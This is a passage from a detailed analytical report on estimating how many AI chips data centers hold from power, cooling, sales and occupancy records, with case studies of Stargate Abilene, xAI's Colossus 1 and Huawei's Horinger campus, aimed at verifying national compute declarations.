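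The trend is a poor substitute for knowing which chips a data center uses. NVIDIA claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. If that held for 8-bit work, one generation would equal about five years of average progress. The 40% trend also describes leading hardware, which Chinese companies often cannot buy. Huawei's 950DT appears to deliver less 8-bit computing per megawatt than the earlier 910C.

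### Guessing the generation

When Epoch AI infers a building's chips from its owner and opening date, it assumes that the chips began operating one quarter after they were sold. It estimates each owner's purchases by dividing NVIDIA's reported revenue among the largest buyers, using analysts' estimates. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of NVIDIA's data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% each to Amazon and Google. It checks some of these shares against each company's capital spending and then converts them into numbers of chips. The resulting estimates of quarterly purchases don't show where a company installed its chips. Microsoft, for example, could send its newest chips to one site and older stock to another that opened on the same day.

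A hall's opening date affects the estimate most when the market is switching chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s and $7.7 billion on GB200s in the last quarter of 2024. In the next quarter, they spent $8.7 billion and $19.8 billion. If a hall's power is split between the generations in the same proportions as spending, and all the older chips are H100s, a 100 MW hall that opened in the first quarter of 2025 would have about 84,000 H100e, and one that opened a quarter later would have 105,000. Satellite images often leave the opening date uncertain by months, so an estimate could easily be off by this much.

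It may also be unclear who owns the chips, especially when one company builds the data center and another supplies the chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta as the speculative owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. On the same day, it replaced many of the Rubin chips in its projection with B300s, and the projected capacity fell from 3.67 million H100e to 2.25 million. The log records no change in the site's power.

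Analysts also cannot identify the chip generation just from knowing that Huawei was the supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026. A hall that opens late that year could hold any of these, as well as 910Bs made earlier.

Epoch AI's revision of its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu shows how large the resulting error can be. The earlier estimate included 100,700 910Cs. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI changed the mix to 22,800 910Cs, 33,300 910Bs, 33,100 950PRs and 83,600 H20s. The estimated capacity fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, so measuring the site's power exactly would not have prevented the error.

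The guess that Zhangbei uses H20s is also weak for the site's last three buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they started up around January 2026, so by its usual rule their chips were sold in the final quarter of 2025. H20 sales had almost stopped by then, with Epoch AI's spending estimates falling from $1.86 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $0.21 billion in the third and zero in the fourth. Alibaba may have had H20s in storage or moved them from another site. If it installed 910Cs instead, those three buildings would hold about 47,000 H100e rather than 16,000, and the site's total would be about 63,000 rather than 32,000. Alibaba also designs its own accelerators, and the total would be different again if it used those.

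### Dependence on sales records

A count made this way depends on sales records, so it has the same weakness as the estimates of the AI share. Smuggled chips show this most clearly. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates of Chinese computing capacity, while ChinaTalk puts the smuggled total at about 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 193,500 to 1,345,000. If a Chinese company filled a site like Zhangbei with 81,000 smuggled GB200s, the site would still use 169 MW. An analyst who relied on recorded sales would still assume the chips were H20s and report 32,000 H100e, when the true capacity would be about 205,000.

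Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns from the capacity of xAI's data centers, so using that figure to estimate what those data centers hold would be circular. The same applies to part of its data on Amazon. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent portions of its ownership data for this purpose. An inspector who combined several published datasets would have to check for the same problem, since two estimates that agree may share a source.

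An analyst without sales records can still use power to set an upper limit on capacity. This requires knowing only the most efficient chip in production, which manufacturers usually advertise. With TPU v7s, the most efficient chips in the table, Zhangbei's 169 MW could support at most about 236,000 H100e at rated power. That limit would disprove a claim of 500,000 H100e, but a government that declared 32,000 could still be hiding about 200,000 more. The limit also rises with each new generation of chips. A lower limit is harder to set, because a government can always claim that its chips are old and inefficient.

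Power records are more useful if declarations must state the model as well as the number of chips. A declaration of 32,000 H100s at Zhangbei would account for only 47 MW, so an inspector would have good reason to reject it. A declaration of 213,000 H20s would match the recorded power, and inspectors could then check the model by opening a random sample of racks, without needing to know who had sold the chips.

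### Old chips and replacements

Estimates based on a building's opening date assume that the original chips are still there. Epoch AI counts the first Papillion building at 21,000 H100e, the same figure it gives for January 2023, and lists TPU v4s among the site's current chips. If Google replaced that building's chips with TPU v7s using the same 79 MW, its capacity would rise to about 110,000 H100e. Recorded power use would dip during the work and then return to its previous level.

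An operator that is short of power has a strong reason to replace old chips with newer ones, because GB200s need only about 28% as much IT power as A100s for the same 8-bit computing. An operator with spare electricity and no legal access to new chips has more reason to keep its old ones running. Old accelerators may therefore stay in service longer in China than in the United States, which would make a single assumed service life for both countries misleading.

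Some chip replacements would be visible from outside the building. A hall built for air-cooled servers may need different cooling for newer racks, and Epoch AI saw Alibaba adding chillers at Zhangbei. But Meta installed its 83,000 GB200 GPUs in traditional air-cooled buildings, so an analyst cannot assume that a building with an older design contains older chips.

Old chips are also hard to count from sales records, which show purchases but not retirements. ChinaTalk's total includes about 198,000 A100s that China probably bought between 2020 and 2022, and does not subtract chips that have since failed. Epoch AI likewise warns that its sales figures differ from active capacity, because old chips have depreciated and some new ones are not yet running. A total based on sales will increasingly exceed the number of working chips as the stock ages, unless smuggling offsets the difference.

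Removed chips may also still work. If the operator of the 100 MW hall replaced its H100s with GB200s, it would have 68,800 used H100s to scrap, store or sell. A buyer could install them in a new building, and an analyst who relied on the building's opening date would assume they were a later generation. Chips in storage would use no electricity, so power records could not reveal them. A government that reported the chips as scrapped would need to provide proof of destruction, or let inspectors count them before they left the hall.

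## Data centers that are built but not full

A data center has no accelerators when construction ends and may take years to fill, so the chip formula includes an occupancy term. In the worked example's 100 MW building, every ten percentage points of occupancy correspond to about 5,300 H100s. An analyst who assumed the building was full when it was 30% full would overcount by about 37,000 chips.

### Why a finished hall may have no chips

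Companies usually install servers last. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and their networks cost more than twice as much as the land, building and utilities. They also lose value quickly, so a company has little reason to buy them before it can switch them on.

A hall may be empty because the developer finished the shell, meaning the building without its computing equipment, before the utility finished the substation that will power it. Large sites also tend to open in phases, so the first hall may be running while the others are empty. Some developers build without a tenant and then fail to find one, though this risks much more money than filing a speculative connection request.

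Other data centers have power ready but not enough chips to fill them. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, which was below its target. Its president blamed the supply of GPUs, which the company could not buy for long periods, according to the China Securities Journal (2026). *全国500座智算中心*, from the Chinese blog 赛格大道 (2026), estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for Chinese-made AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. It also describes a computing park in western China with a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, where fewer than 20% of the racks contain equipment. An analyst who relied on the hall's design would probably overcount its chips by a factor of five or more.

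### The claim that 80% is unused

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. It attributed the figure to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, and did not explain how they had calculated it.

A later version of the claim covers far more buildings. According to Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), the JPMorgan report *Beyond the Benchmarks* mentioned an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centers may be idle. This estimate probably goes back to the same Chinese reports. Guancha objects that it lumps AI centers together with ordinary hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers.

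A July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), seems to support the original claim. Four sources put utilization at around 20% to 30%, though Reuters did not define the term. Reuters also reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in these centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager at a server company said local governments and investors had built without considering real demand, because they expected the state and its companies to become customers.

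Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Cancellations are poor evidence of empty halls, because a developer may cancel before construction starts.

### Empty racks and idle chips

An agreement that counts accelerators would include idle chips but not empty racks. Reports of low utilization often leave unclear whether the chips are idle or the racks are empty. Guancha lists five measures that Chinese companies use. Only one measures occupancy, the share of racks with equipment in them. The other four are the share of equipment that is switched on, the load on the chips, the share of computing that contributes to training, and the share that earns revenue.

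The other measures can be low even in a data center full of busy chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, says in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that reaching 40% to 50% of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed during training is fairly good. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a usage rate below 5% on privately held servers, but that figure is for general-purpose processors, so it has no bearing on the number of accelerators.

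The published figures for China measure several different things:

| Where | Rate | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI centers nationwide, 2025 | 20–30% | Utilization, undefined | Malay Mail |
| AI centers nationwide, 2025 | 36.8% | Chip-hours used, out of those supplied | 赛格大道, citing CAICT |
| AI centers nationwide, 2026 | About 30% | Average use of computing power | 赛格大道, citing Inspur |
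| A small center in western China | Under 50% | Racks with equipment | Guancha |
| The same center | Under 30% | Use of the installed servers | Guancha |
| Ningbo, since January 2023 | Over 80% | Use of computing power | CAICT |

For the small western center, multiplying the two rates gives overall use below 15%. But up to half of its racks may contain servers, and those servers' chips would belong in a declaration even if nobody used them.

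CAICT's 36.8% is the most precise national figure, but it cannot cover all of China's AI chips. The 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied in 2025 equal about 434,000 chips available all year, while CAICT cites a market estimate that more than 2.7 million accelerators were sold in China in 2024. CAICT's figure may cover only computing that centers offer to outside customers, and so leave out the chips that large technology companies use themselves.

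The number of chips implied by a utilization figure depends on how the operator defines utilization. Suppose two operators each report 30% utilization for a 100 MW building. The first has filled 30% of its racks, and its 15,900 H100s are always busy. The second has filled every rack, but its 52,900 H100s are busy only 30% of the time. If the equipment draws 75% of its rated power when busy and 18% when idle, the first building averages 22.5 MW and the second 35.1 MW. The second has 3.3 times as many chips but uses only 1.6 times as much electricity.

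A government that owned the second building could falsely declare that it held 15,900 chips, as the first does. Those chips could account for at most 30 MW, and the meter reading would be higher, which would reveal that the declaration was false. But if the operator switched off its servers whenever they had no work, the second building would also average 22.5 MW, and the meter reading would be consistent with the declaration.

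### China after demand rose

Demand for computing grew rapidly in 2026, but reports of idle centers continued. By June, China had more than 500 AI computing centers operating and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to the blog 赛格大道. The blog says that more than half of the operating centers are empty, although most of its evidence is about low use. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that hardly any chip in the company's cloud servers was idle.

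China may have both a surplus and a shortage of computing capacity. Liang (2026) reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced capacity was scarce while low-end and mid-range capacity was underused, partly because of incompatible software. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, the manager of a Shanghai network company told a conference in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time.

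The reasons for empty space also seem to have changed. In the 2025 reports, the main reason was a lack of customers. According to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二* (2026), Goldman Sachs found that by July 2026 Chinese customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce. In August, *AI算力產业链业绩爆发 交付与电力成为关键变量* (杨, 2026) described the bottleneck as shifting toward equipment deliveries and electricity.

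Official statistics give little indication of how full the buildings are. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 13.73 million standard racks in operation at the end of 2025, but no occupancy rate. CAICT counted 10.85 million in June 2025. If both used the same definition, about a fifth of the racks were less than six months old, and many of those may not have been full yet. Sixth Tone reports only a target, set by China's state planner, of getting at least 60% of data centers online by the end of the year.

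An analyst should therefore not apply one occupancy rate to every building in China. A data center's owner is a better guide to how full it is. CAICT found that use varied widely and that centers led by local governments had the most room for improvement. But use at one of these, a county-level center in Lichuan, passed 80% within three months of the center launching a new AI service.

### Two large Chinese campuses

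Envision, a Chinese energy company, announced in August 2026 that its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, had entered operation. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives the planned capacity as 2 GW. The design reportedly allows for up to a million accelerators, but the first phase is about 200 MW. At the same power per chip, that phase would hold about 100,000 accelerators when full. An estimate that counted the whole campus as operating would therefore be at least ten times too high.

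Totals for the region can mislead in the same way. 赛格大道 reports that Ulanqab's capacity grew more than tenfold, from about 1.2 GW in 2025 to 12.5 GW in June 2026, but the 2025 figure covers online capacity, while the 2026 figure includes planned sites.

Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has finished a 1 GW data center for Chinese-made chips and switched on part of it, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (Tom's Hardware). The claim comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg and did not say where the site is or how much of it is running.

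Z.ai would probably fill the site with Huawei chips, because it reportedly trained a recent model entirely on them. At about 1,380 W of IT power per Ascend 910C, a gigawatt would run 725,000 chips if it is all IT power, or 557,000 if it is facility power at a PUE of 1.3. That is between 69% and 89% of the around 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reported that Z.ai had built or operated several clusters of more than 10,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs needs only about 14 MW of IT power.

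### Empty halls in the United States

Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two newly built data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them with power. Each was designed for about 48 MW. If that is IT power, an analyst who assumed both buildings were full would overcount by 66,000 H100s.

Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. He did not say how many, so his remark cannot be used to correct an estimate of Microsoft's total chip count.

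The satellite images that contradicted Fermi America's claim about Project Matador in Texas also showed no progress from month to month, according to Cleanview. None of the data-center buildings had gone up, so in this case images could establish that no chips were installed.

These cases do not show how common empty halls are. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute a widely repeated claim about delays and cancellations. They say it began with a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts and that other outlets repeated it in stronger terms within days. They recommend checking each project's filings instead. Even an accurate count of delayed projects would not show how full the finished ones are.

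### Chips without a hall

Occupancy errors make an estimate too high, but chips in storage make it too low because they draw no power. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) describes graphics cards in China that their owners had never unboxed, after a rush in which a single A100 cost nearly 100,000 yuan. Stored chips take up little space. An eight-chip H100 server has a volume of about 0.15 cubic meters, based on NVIDIA's published dimensions, so 50,000 H100s would fill about 960 cubic meters, or roughly 15 large shipping containers, before packaging.

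Storing chips is expensive for a company, because they become outdated while earning nothing. A government preparing to break an agreement might accept that cost. If it also had an empty hall that was finished and powered, it could start using the stored chips much sooner than if it still had to build one.

### Records that narrow the range

The table shows how different records could narrow the estimate for the worked example's 100 MW building if it is used only for AI:

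| Evidence | H100s in the building |
|---|---|
| Built capacity alone | 0–52,900 |
| Tenants have leased 60% of the capacity | 0–31,700 |
| Cooling equipment is in place for half of the halls | 0–26,500 |
| Highest IT load in a month is 12 MW | At least 8,300 |
| Lowest IT load in the same month is 5 MW | At most 21,500 switched on |

The lease figure is the weakest of these because a tenant may pay for space long before it has chips to put there, and the owner may use the unleased space itself. Leases still help identify who controls the chips. World Journal reports that ByteDance, which accounts for about a fifth of China's delivered data-center capacity, rents nearly all of its space.

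Turning fans and other signs of operation can show that a hall is in use. Missing cooling equipment is better evidence of whether a hall is in use, because a hall without it cannot run many servers. Occupancy reports would be more direct evidence if they stated the share of racks that hold equipment. Epoch AI already uses a rack occupancy of 76% for one building at Huawei's Horinger site.

Meter readings can narrow the range from both sides. The highest load gives a minimum number of chips, as in the earlier examples. The lowest load gives a maximum, because an idle server still uses electricity. In the Brookhaven measurements, an idle H100 server drew 1.86 kW, or about 230 W per chip. If the IT load fell to 5 MW at any moment, no more than about 21,500 such chips could have been on. Together, the two readings give a range of 8,300 to 21,500 chips, a quarter as wide as the original.

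The same method can track a building as it fills. Every 1,000 H100s that an operator installs and leaves on should raise the lowest load by at least 0.23 MW, even when the chips are idle. The 54 Texas data centers averaged only 20% of their approved connection in their first 1,000 days, so an inspector might have to follow the readings for years. The inspector would also need to look inside the racks occasionally, because a switched-off server adds nothing to the load.

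## Three sites measured by several records

Analysts who cannot see a site's meter readings have to combine other records, and three large sites show how well that works. Companies have disclosed the number of chips at two of them, Stargate Abilene in Texas and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, so analysts can compare the power records with those counts. At the third, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, analysts have to infer the number.

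### Stargate Abilene

The developer Crusoe is building eight data-center buildings at Abilene. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI compared figures for the site's facility power from six sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

Epoch AI's methodology page doesn't itemize the six. It describes some as direct reports of power and others as results from the cooling and chip models, and it shows the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines as evidence of capacity. Several of these figures are public. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, according to Epoch AI, and 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Permit documents cited by Cleanview give the on-site gas turbines an initial capacity of 360 MW. The table converts each figure to facility power,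 using a peak PUE of 1.4 for the first three rows:

| Record | Published figure | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's power figure | 103 MW of IT power per building | 144 MW |
| Crusoe's chip figure | 50,000 GPUs per building | 146 MW |
| Oracle's statement, September 2026 | 618 MW for six buildings | 144 MW |
| Substations | 200 MW and 1 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Gas turbines | 360 MW for the site | 45 MW |

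Four of the five rows are within 3 MW of Epoch AI's 147 MW. Dividing 147 by 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, which matches an earlier version of the site page that listed 421 MW for four buildings, or about 105 MW each. The current version uses Crusoe's 103 MW. The midpoint of Epoch AI's range would have been about 165 MW, so Epoch AI seems to have given the companies' own figures more weight than the others.

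That was probably the right choice, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW, so Oracle may have been repeating the design figure. With the combined overhead of 1.74, the chip formula turns 103 MW into 49,300 GPUs, 1% below Crusoe's 50,000. But the 50,000 may also be a design figure, which engineers would have calculated from the same server ratings that Epoch AI uses. The formula's 13% error at Meta's GB200 cluster better indicates its accuracy when the operator has changed the power limits.

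None of the figures in the table is close to 190 MW. That estimate may have come from the cooling model, whose usual error is large enough to explain the difference. An analyst without Crusoe's chip count would have had to consider the whole range of power estimates, which corresponds to 47,600 to 65,000 GPUs per building.

An analyst needs to know what each power source is for. The turbines can supply less than a third of the site's needs, so an estimate based on them alone would miss most of the chips. Crusoe says the site draws mainly on the grid. Together, the grid connection and the turbines could supply 1.56 GW, enough for about 534,000 GPUs, which is more than the 400,000 in Crusoe's design.

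Epoch AI wrote that the smaller substation's 200 MW was enough for the first two buildings, but those buildings have 206 MW of IT power before cooling. They could have run on 200 MW if the servers drew well below their ratings, or if the turbines supplied the rest. A grid record from that period would have shown the substation's limit rather than the buildings' full requirement.

### How Abilene filled up

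Epoch AI also had to work out when each building's chips started running. In November 2025, it thought that a September image showed the first two buildings in operation. It now counts only the first as operating from that date, because cars were neatly parked beside it while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. For the second building's opening date, Epoch AI uses December 24, the expected completion date for four data halls in a Texas building filing.

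Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but fewer cars were parked there than at the first two. Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI allowed another month and dated the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23. An analyst who counted every building that looked complete in March would have included about 100,000 GPUs too early.

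Later in the year, the estimate may instead have been too low. In late July, Epoch AI could not confirm that any of the last four buildings was operating, and its estimate stayed at 412 MW. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings to the customer. Epoch AI raised its estimate to 618 MW from that day, although the chips may have started up earlier. It also assumed that "delivered" meant the chips were installed and ready to use.

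Epoch AI estimated the opening dates of the last two buildings by analogy. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would also need seven more months and estimated that it would open on November 1. The seven months are based on an April opening for Building 3, but the same page now puts that opening in late May. Using the later date would move Building 8's opening to late November.

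The site's current total of 824 MW therefore combines 618 MW that Oracle has announced with 206 MW that Epoch AI expected by November. Company statements support 300,000 of the corresponding GPUs, and the other 100,000 depend on the construction schedule.

### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis in April 2024 and had the first chips running that summer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025, based on statements by Elon Musk and the company. Another 30,000 GB200 GPUs followed in July, for a total of 230,000.

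The AI company Anthropic gave a second figure in May 2026, when it agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, which it put at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Musk had an incentive to exaggerate the size of his own site, but Anthropic was the customer and had a reason to check what it was getting. Its figure is good support for a total close to 230,000, although it may have come from the seller.

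Epoch AI's 340 MW of IT power follows from these disclosures. It assigned 278 MW to the first 200,000 chips, or 1,390 W each, and 62 MW to the GB200s. Because Epoch AI calculated the power from the chips, the match between the two is no test of a power-based estimate. The other records provide that test. The table shows how many H100s each could support under the worked example's assumptions:

| Record | Facility power | H100s |
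|---|---|---|
| Original substation | 8 MW | 4,200 |
| Both substations in use in May 2025 | 150 MW | 79,400 |
| Grid supply after the planned expansion | 300 MW | 158,700 |
| 35 gas turbines | 422 MW | 223,300 |
| Gas turbines leased from Solaris | about 240 MW | 127,000 |
| Cooling equipment | 200–500 MW | 105,800–264,500 |

The first three rows come from the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the utility reported in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 8 MW through an existing substation and 142 MW through a new one. xAI had requested another 150 MW, which the utility expected to deliver that fall. Cleanview later concluded from satellite images that the added substation was complete and that the site had 300 MW of grid power.

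The grid records would have led to a large undercount of the site's chips in its first year. From the 150 MW of grid power in May 2025, an analyst would have estimated 79,400 H100s, about 40% of the 200,000 that xAI had disclosed. The error might have been even larger in February. Epoch AI saw that the new substation was still "almost connected" on March 6, after xAI had reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Unless the utility had already upgraded the old substation, its 8 MW could have powered only about 4,200 GPUs.

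On-site generators made up the difference. According to Cleanview, mobile generators from VoltaGrid had arrived about four months before the site started up. Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)* gives the 35 gas turbines photographed in spring 2025 a combined capacity of 422 MW. Adding the grid's 150 MW gives 572 MW, enough for about 303,000 H100s, about 50% more than xAI had disclosed. The photographs could show the site's generating capacity, but not how many turbines had to run at once.

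Estimates of turbine capacity also differ because they cover different equipment. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports about 240 MW of turbines leased from Solaris, an energy company, at the Memphis site. The photographs included every turbine, whoever owned it, so an analyst with only Solaris's records might have missed more than 40% of the generating capacity.

### What the turbine permits covered

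xAI had 20 turbines beyond the 15 in the permit process, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation of the company's permitting rights. But according to Wikipedia, the Shelby County Health Department, the local regulator, told NPR that it regulated gas-burning generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days.

xAI disclosed that it had 200,000 chips in February 2025, about 300 days after construction began in April 2024. A company could therefore have brought in temporary turbines, filled the building with chips and started training before the county required a permit. An AI agreement that relied on permits would need to cover portable generators from the day they arrived.

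In July 2025, the county approved 15 permanent turbines. If these were the turbines with a total capacity of 240 MW, the 12 visible that October could supply about 192 MW. With the grid's planned 300 MW, the site would have 492 MW, more than it needed for 230,000 GPUs at rated power.

The grid alone could almost supply the site's normal load. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 340 MW of IT power would require 408 MW from the grid and turbines. If all the IT equipment drew 75% of its rating, the average for servers in the GPT-3 training run, the site would need only 306 MW. This may explain why the utility's 300 MW, Anthropic's "more than 300 MW" and Epoch AI's 340 MW are all compatible with the same chips.

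### Changing the cooling in Memphis

For cooling, the Federation of American Scientists cites an Epoch AI range of about 200 to 500 MW and describes it as in line with the published 300 MW. The figures do agree, but this is weak evidence because the range is wide enough to fit either 110,000 or 260,000 H100s. The 300 MW is also a figure for grid supply, not an independent measurement of what the building needed. It converts to 158,700 H100s, a fifth below the 200,000 chips that xAI had already disclosed.

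The site was unusual because it had both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some of the chillers and was adding large towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW and its estimate of computing capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e.

There is no sign that any chips left the building. Epoch AI restored the earlier estimate in November because the utility had expected the third substation to be ready by then. An image from February 2026 showed the substation connected and every chiller disconnected or gone. The lower estimate may have matched the computing capacity xAI could use that fall, but a government declaring its chips would have had to report all 230,000 throughout. An inspector who saw cooling equipment disappear would therefore need to find out whether the operator had also removed chips.

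### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page summarizes Ben Cottier's November 6, 2026 report, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which estimates that the Horinger campus has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, currently the world's largest AI data center. The Spanish technology site Xataka gives the underlying figures and explains that the estimate comes from satellite images rather than official data.

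Epoch AI started by counting and measuring the cooling equipment. Four buildings have dense cooling, with a total capacity of 286 MW, and three of them are operating. Epoch AI estimates that those three contain 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, which together provide about 81,000 H100e.

Xataka doesn't specify whether the 286 MW is IT or facility power. It appears to be the IT power the buildings could support if every rack were in use. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a rack occupancy of about 76%. Its projection of 75,600 chips for a building designed for 100,000 implies an unrounded rate of 75.6%, and 75.6% of 286 MW is 216 MW. That is the total Epoch AI gives for the four buildings:

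| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |

The occupancy rate is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. It is a reported average for the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area, not a count of Huawei's racks. Huawei may have filled its buildings faster than other companies in the area, or Building 5 may have been half empty when its fans started running. With the other assumptions unchanged, the three operating buildings would hold about 75,000 chips at 50% occupancy and about 149,000 at full occupancy.

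### Checking Horinger's power

Epoch AI compared its cooling estimate of 286 MW with two other records. According to Xataka, the campus has a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both figures are close enough to the estimate to suggest that Epoch AI identified the cooling equipment correctly. A mistake like the one at Microsoft's Wisconsin site would probably have made the figures differ much more.

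The comparison is less reassuring if the 286 MW is IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, four full buildings would need 343 MW, more than the substation can supply, although at 76% occupancy they would need 259 MW, which is within its capacity. Huawei may have planned for partly filled halls or have another grid supply, or the cooling model's estimate could be too high. If the substation is the only supply, it limits the buildings to about 253 MW of IT power, 11% less than the cooling estimate.

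The generators don't resolve this. At the same PUE, their 230 MW could support 192 MW of IT power, which is slightly less than the estimate for four buildings but more than the 170 MW for the three in operation. Huawei might also have chosen to back up only part of the load.

Both checks depend on what else the equipment supplies. Epoch AI finds cooling suitable for AI in the campus's West and South Zones but not in its third, the North Zone. If the North Zone shares the substation, less of the 304 MW is available for accelerators. Epoch AI's four-building estimate also leaves out any chips in the North Zone. Leaving them out is reasonable for dense Ascend systems, but Huawei could have put older accelerators there at ordinary rack density.

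### From power to Ascend chips

Epoch AI had no chip count like Crusoe's for the operating buildings, so it inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales. It is safer to assume that Huawei uses its own chips than to guess which chips a company with several suppliers uses. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Horinger's 105,000 910Cs would be about 16% of the 910Cs projected for 2025, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites.

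Building 1 opened while the 910C was replacing the 910B, and it has the lowest estimated computing capacity per megawatt of the three operating buildings. This suggests that Epoch AI placed the 8,000 910Bs there. A wrong guess about which chips are in Building 5 would matter more, because that building accounts for almost half of the operating IT power. It opened in August 2026, when Huawei was also making the newer 950PR.

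The power per chip adds a smaller error. Epoch AI's figures imply 1,504 W for each of the 113,000 chips, compared with about 1,380 W per 910C at VNET's site in Ulanqab. Using the lower value would raise the estimate to about 123,000 chips.

Epoch AI has fairly good evidence that the buildings are operating. It saw colored motion marks on cooling-tower fans at all three and vapor above some of Building 1's towers in March 2026. Building 4 had its towers then but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI waited until May to count it. For Building 2, it used a local-government notice about a completion filing in September and allowed three months to install the servers. Some Chinese filings are therefore available, but this one helped only with the date, not the number of chips.

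### Comparing the three sites

The power figures do not vary most at the site with the fewest filings:

| Site | Estimated accelerators | Basis of the count | Highest power figure divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 400,000 | Crusoe's 50,000 per building | 1.4, across six sources |
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 | Disclosures by Musk and xAI | 2.5, from cooling alone |
| Huawei Horinger | 113,000 | Cooling, average occupancy and chip sales | 1.3, across cooling, substation and generators |

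Horinger's three power figures are about as close together as Abilene's six, but converting them into chips adds uncertainty. If the three operating buildings are between 50% and 100% occupied, and the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the number of chips could be anywhere from about 53,000 to 209,000, even if Epoch AI has the right chip models. If the 304 MW substation is the only supply, the upper end falls to about 168,000, which is still more than three times the lower end.

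If a government under-declared the GPUs at Abilene by a fifth, it would declare 320,000. Those GPUs would need 117 MW of facility power per building, 22 MW less than the lowest of Epoch AI's six estimates. The government could claim that some racks were empty, but it would have to explain Oracle's statement that it had delivered the capacity.

At Colossus 1, a declaration of 184,000 GPUs would fall well inside the range estimated from cooling records. The best evidence against that declaration would be Anthropic's statement that it was getting more than 220,000 GPUs. Power records would add little, because the operator could attribute the surplus to spare cooling and generators.

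At Horinger, the government could declare 90,000 chips instead of 113,000 and claim that occupancy was 60% instead of 76%. The substation, generator and cooling records would not contradict this, so an inspector would need to count the occupied racks.

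## From individual sites to a national total

A government's declaration would cover its whole territory, so an inspector who has estimated a few large campuses still has to account for the chips everywhere else. The inspector could add up the known sites and correct for those nobody has found, or start with the country's electricity consumption and subtract what isn't used for AI.

### Adding up the known sites

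Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW of facility power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it had found held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

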